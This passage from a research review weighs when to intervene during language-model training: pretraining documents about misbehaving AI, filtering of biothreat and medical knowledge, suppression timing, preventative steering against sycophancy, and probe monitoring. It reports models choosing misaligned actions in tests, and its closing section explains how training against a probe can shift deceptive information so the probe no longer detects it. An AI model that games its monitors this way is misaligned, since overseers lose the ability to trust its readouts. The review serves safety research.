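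Some of this benefit survived post-training. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the misaligned rate was 9% with the extra documents and 34% without them. However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. Post-training that targeted the tested behaviour might have left a smaller difference.

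Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared. They added about 5.5 billion tokens of invented text throughout one model's training, and 0.5 billion tokens during only the last 1% of another's. In the base models, the late documents changed the answers more. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on them at the end. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could be chance. The late documents therefore worked about as well with roughly a tenth of the text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same change takes more training later.

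The effect of early shaping can even reverse after post-training. Adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout the base model's training raised its misaligned rate from 45% to 51%. After post-training, however, this model chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained without the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When the examples came late in training, the increase survived post-training. So developers can't assume that post-training will leave the effects of pretraining unchanged.

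### Knowledge is easier to keep out than to remove

The best evidence for acting before the end of pretraining concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about it. A post-training method that scrambles the model's activations on the subject failed quickly under fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

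Filtering also seems to work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training data. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Undoing the filtering took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing a method that removes knowledge after pretraining.

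These results compare pretraining with post-training, while Glarou and Jaggi (2026) vary the timing within pretraining in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals, took a training step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. This suppression began at 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining. Unlike the study of safety data, they kept the number of suppression steps fixed. They also tuned the strength of these steps so that the loss on ordinary text was about the same.

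In the table, resistance is the amount of medical fine-tuning needed to catch up with an unfiltered model, divided by the amount needed after filtering alone. The biology columns show how much worse the model was at biology questions than an unfiltered model.

| Weights | Resistance, start at 0% | Resistance, start at 60% | Biology loss, start at 0% | Biology loss, start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
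| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.7 | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.8 | +0.73 | +0.96 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | 16.0 | +0.70 | +1.02 |

Suppression that started later in pretraining held better but did more damage to a neighbouring subject. The premise that late changes "cost more or hold less well" therefore combines two claims, one of which can be true without the other. Starting at either point worked better than waiting until pretraining was over. In a model with a billion weights, suppression from the beginning gave a resistance of 20.4, compared with 1.5 for a method applied after pretraining.

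Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model's representations of medicine and other subjects may not have separated yet early in training, so suppressing one also disrupts the others. This would connect the effect of intervening at a given time to when a concept becomes distinct, but they did not measure the representations. The biology results don't obviously support the explanation, since starting early caused less damage at every size. The explanation could still be right if early suppression had to be gentler to keep the ordinary loss the same.

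Even the highest resistance is modest in absolute terms. The billion-weight model caught up after 2.1 million tokens of medical text, equal to 0.01% of its pretraining tokens. Slow relearning is also an imperfect sign that a model lacks the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rescale attention weights that leaves a model's outputs unchanged but can make an unfiltered model slower to fine-tune than a filtered one.

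More importantly, filtering may work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works when a capability depends on precise facts from a small set of documents. A model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any such facts. This is consistent with Maini and colleagues' results, in which training only on the safest text raised compliance after the mathematics from 38.8% to 43.8%. Most of the directions in this report concern behaviour or judgement, so the success of filtering is only indirect evidence about them.

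### What becomes possible, and when

During training, a developer can choose data, monitor the model or steer it. These options depend on different properties of the model, so they become possible at different times.

| Action | What it needs | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | no direction | the first token |
| Monitoring with probes | a decodable concept | about 4 billion tokens for moral meaning in context (OLMo 2) |
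| Steering during training | a steerable concept | about 13 billion tokens for three character traits (OLMo 3) |

Developers already choose data for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data, followed by separate safety training. A classifier can sort the text before the model exists, so filtering can start regardless of the order in which the model learns concepts. That order could still affect how useful the data is. Text explaining why a lie was wrong may have little effect on a model that can't yet follow the story, though no study described here has tested this.

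Monitoring requires a probe whose score exceeds the lexical floor, as the transfer score for moral context did in OLMo 2 by 4.2 billion tokens. A developer could compute a new probe at each checkpoint and watch whether a concept gets clearer or a trait gets stronger after a change in the data. Probes from earlier checkpoints are less suitable because the directions rotate during training.

Such a monitor may still work after filtering. Rathi and Radford found that a probe could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the model mainly distinguishes familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A probe for a filtered subject could therefore flag any unfamiliar text, and would be little help in telling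 one danger from another.

How early steering can start is less certain than for the other interventions. Directions for emotions did not steer CrystalCoder until hundreds of billions of tokens into training, although much of that delay may be due to the method. Even the OLMo 3 result shows only that a direction can change what the model writes, not that it can change what the model learns.

### Steering that prevents a trait from being learned

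In preventative steering, the developer adds a trait's direction to the activations while the model trains on text that would teach the trait, then removes it after training. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change to produce it.

Suppose fitting the training text requires activations that score 10 on sycophancy, and the unmodified model's activations score 0. If the added vector supplies 6, training only has to change the weights enough to supply the other 4. When the vector is removed after training, the model scores 4, instead of the 10 it would have scored if trained without the vector.

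Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three finished assistants in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the assistants on text that teaches sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), which raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows trait expression when the same fine-tuning included the strongest steering. The last column shows how often the assistants complied with harmful requests after training on the hallucination text, without steering and with the strongest steering.

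| Assistant | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful compliance, hallucination text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% to 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% to 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% to 6.3% |

Steering prevented only part of the trait. It hardly affected general knowledge or the coherence of the answers, but it changed refusals far more than hallucination. Much of that change may have restored refusals that the hallucination text had weakened. With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and varied in direction. In Llama, compliance on one set of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9%, while compliance on another fell. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the results give developers good reason to test refusals whenever they steer another trait.

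Steering during pretraining would be harder because the direction would keep moving, and an outdated vector would supply less of the trait. If its cosine with the current direction were 0.3, a push of 6 would contribute only 1.8 in the example above, and the weights would have to supply the other 8.2. The developer would have to recompute the vector regularly, which requires a model that can write coherently enough to show the trait.

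It is also unclear whether a developer should want this to work completely. A model needs some representation of manipulation to recognise it in a user's request. In the toxicity experiment, models that had trained on some toxic text were easier to steer away from toxicity. Preventing a model from behaving badly could therefore conflict with teaching it what bad behaviour is. The fine-tuning tests can't show whether a model can learn this during pretraining without also learning to behave badly.

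### Do the results apply to larger models?

The models in these timing experiments have between 113 million and 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models. Suppression became much harder to undo as models grew. Filtering did not consistently become harder to undo, but in Rathi and Radford's experiments its advantage over removing knowledge after pretraining grew with model size. The advantage of intervening before pretraining ends may therefore be greater in the largest models.

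The best time to intervene within pretraining is harder to predict. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early suppression becomes more attractive as models get larger. The biology results support this conclusion, since the extra damage from starting late grew from 0.17 in the smallest model to 0.23 in the middle one and 0.32 in the largest. The resistance results don't change steadily with size. An early start kept 83% of the late start's resistance in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with only one random seed.

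### Is it worth acting before post-training?

Post-training largely creates the refusal direction and changes several others, so a developer might intervene only then. This may well be enough for refusals in ordinary use, as Maini and colleagues' near-zero rates after instruction tuning suggest. A reason to also intervene during pretraining is that someone may train the model further. This matters most for models with public weights, because their developers can't control later fine-tuning.

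The choice of checkpoint for post-training can also affect the result, because models switch between ways of generalising during pretraining. The results from adding documents about well-behaved AI late in pretraining suggest a low-compute compromise. A developer can intervene in the last few per cent of pretraining and try several versions of that stage without repeating the rest.

### What happens when training acts on the readout?

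A probe becomes a less reliable monitor if training also rewards the model for scoring well on it. Suppose a model's activations on deceptive and honest texts differ by (2, 0), and the developer uses a probe to measure the difference in the first number and penalises it. Training could remove the information, changing the difference to (0, 0), or move it, changing the difference to (0, 2). The original probe would measure zero in both cases, but a new probe could still separate the texts in the second.

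The evidence on this is indirect. In one version of Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppression and ordinary training shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. At 224 million weights, sharing made suppression seem much stronger: the loss on medical text rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the model ended up less resistant to fine-tuning than it was without sharing (2.5 against 3.4). The experiment measured loss on text and did not use a probe, but it shows how training can produce a large measured effect without a lasting change in the model.

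A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the probe's output out of the loss. A probe that only raises an alarm puts no direct pressure on the model to evade it. Repeatedly using the same probe to choose data or checkpoints applies some pressure, because it favours anything that lowers the probe's score, whatever the reason. It is safer to hold back some probes and test sets from all such decisions, fit new probes after each change and check the model's behaviour as well. New probes would catch information that has moved to another direction, but they could miss a concept that the model no longer encodes linearly.
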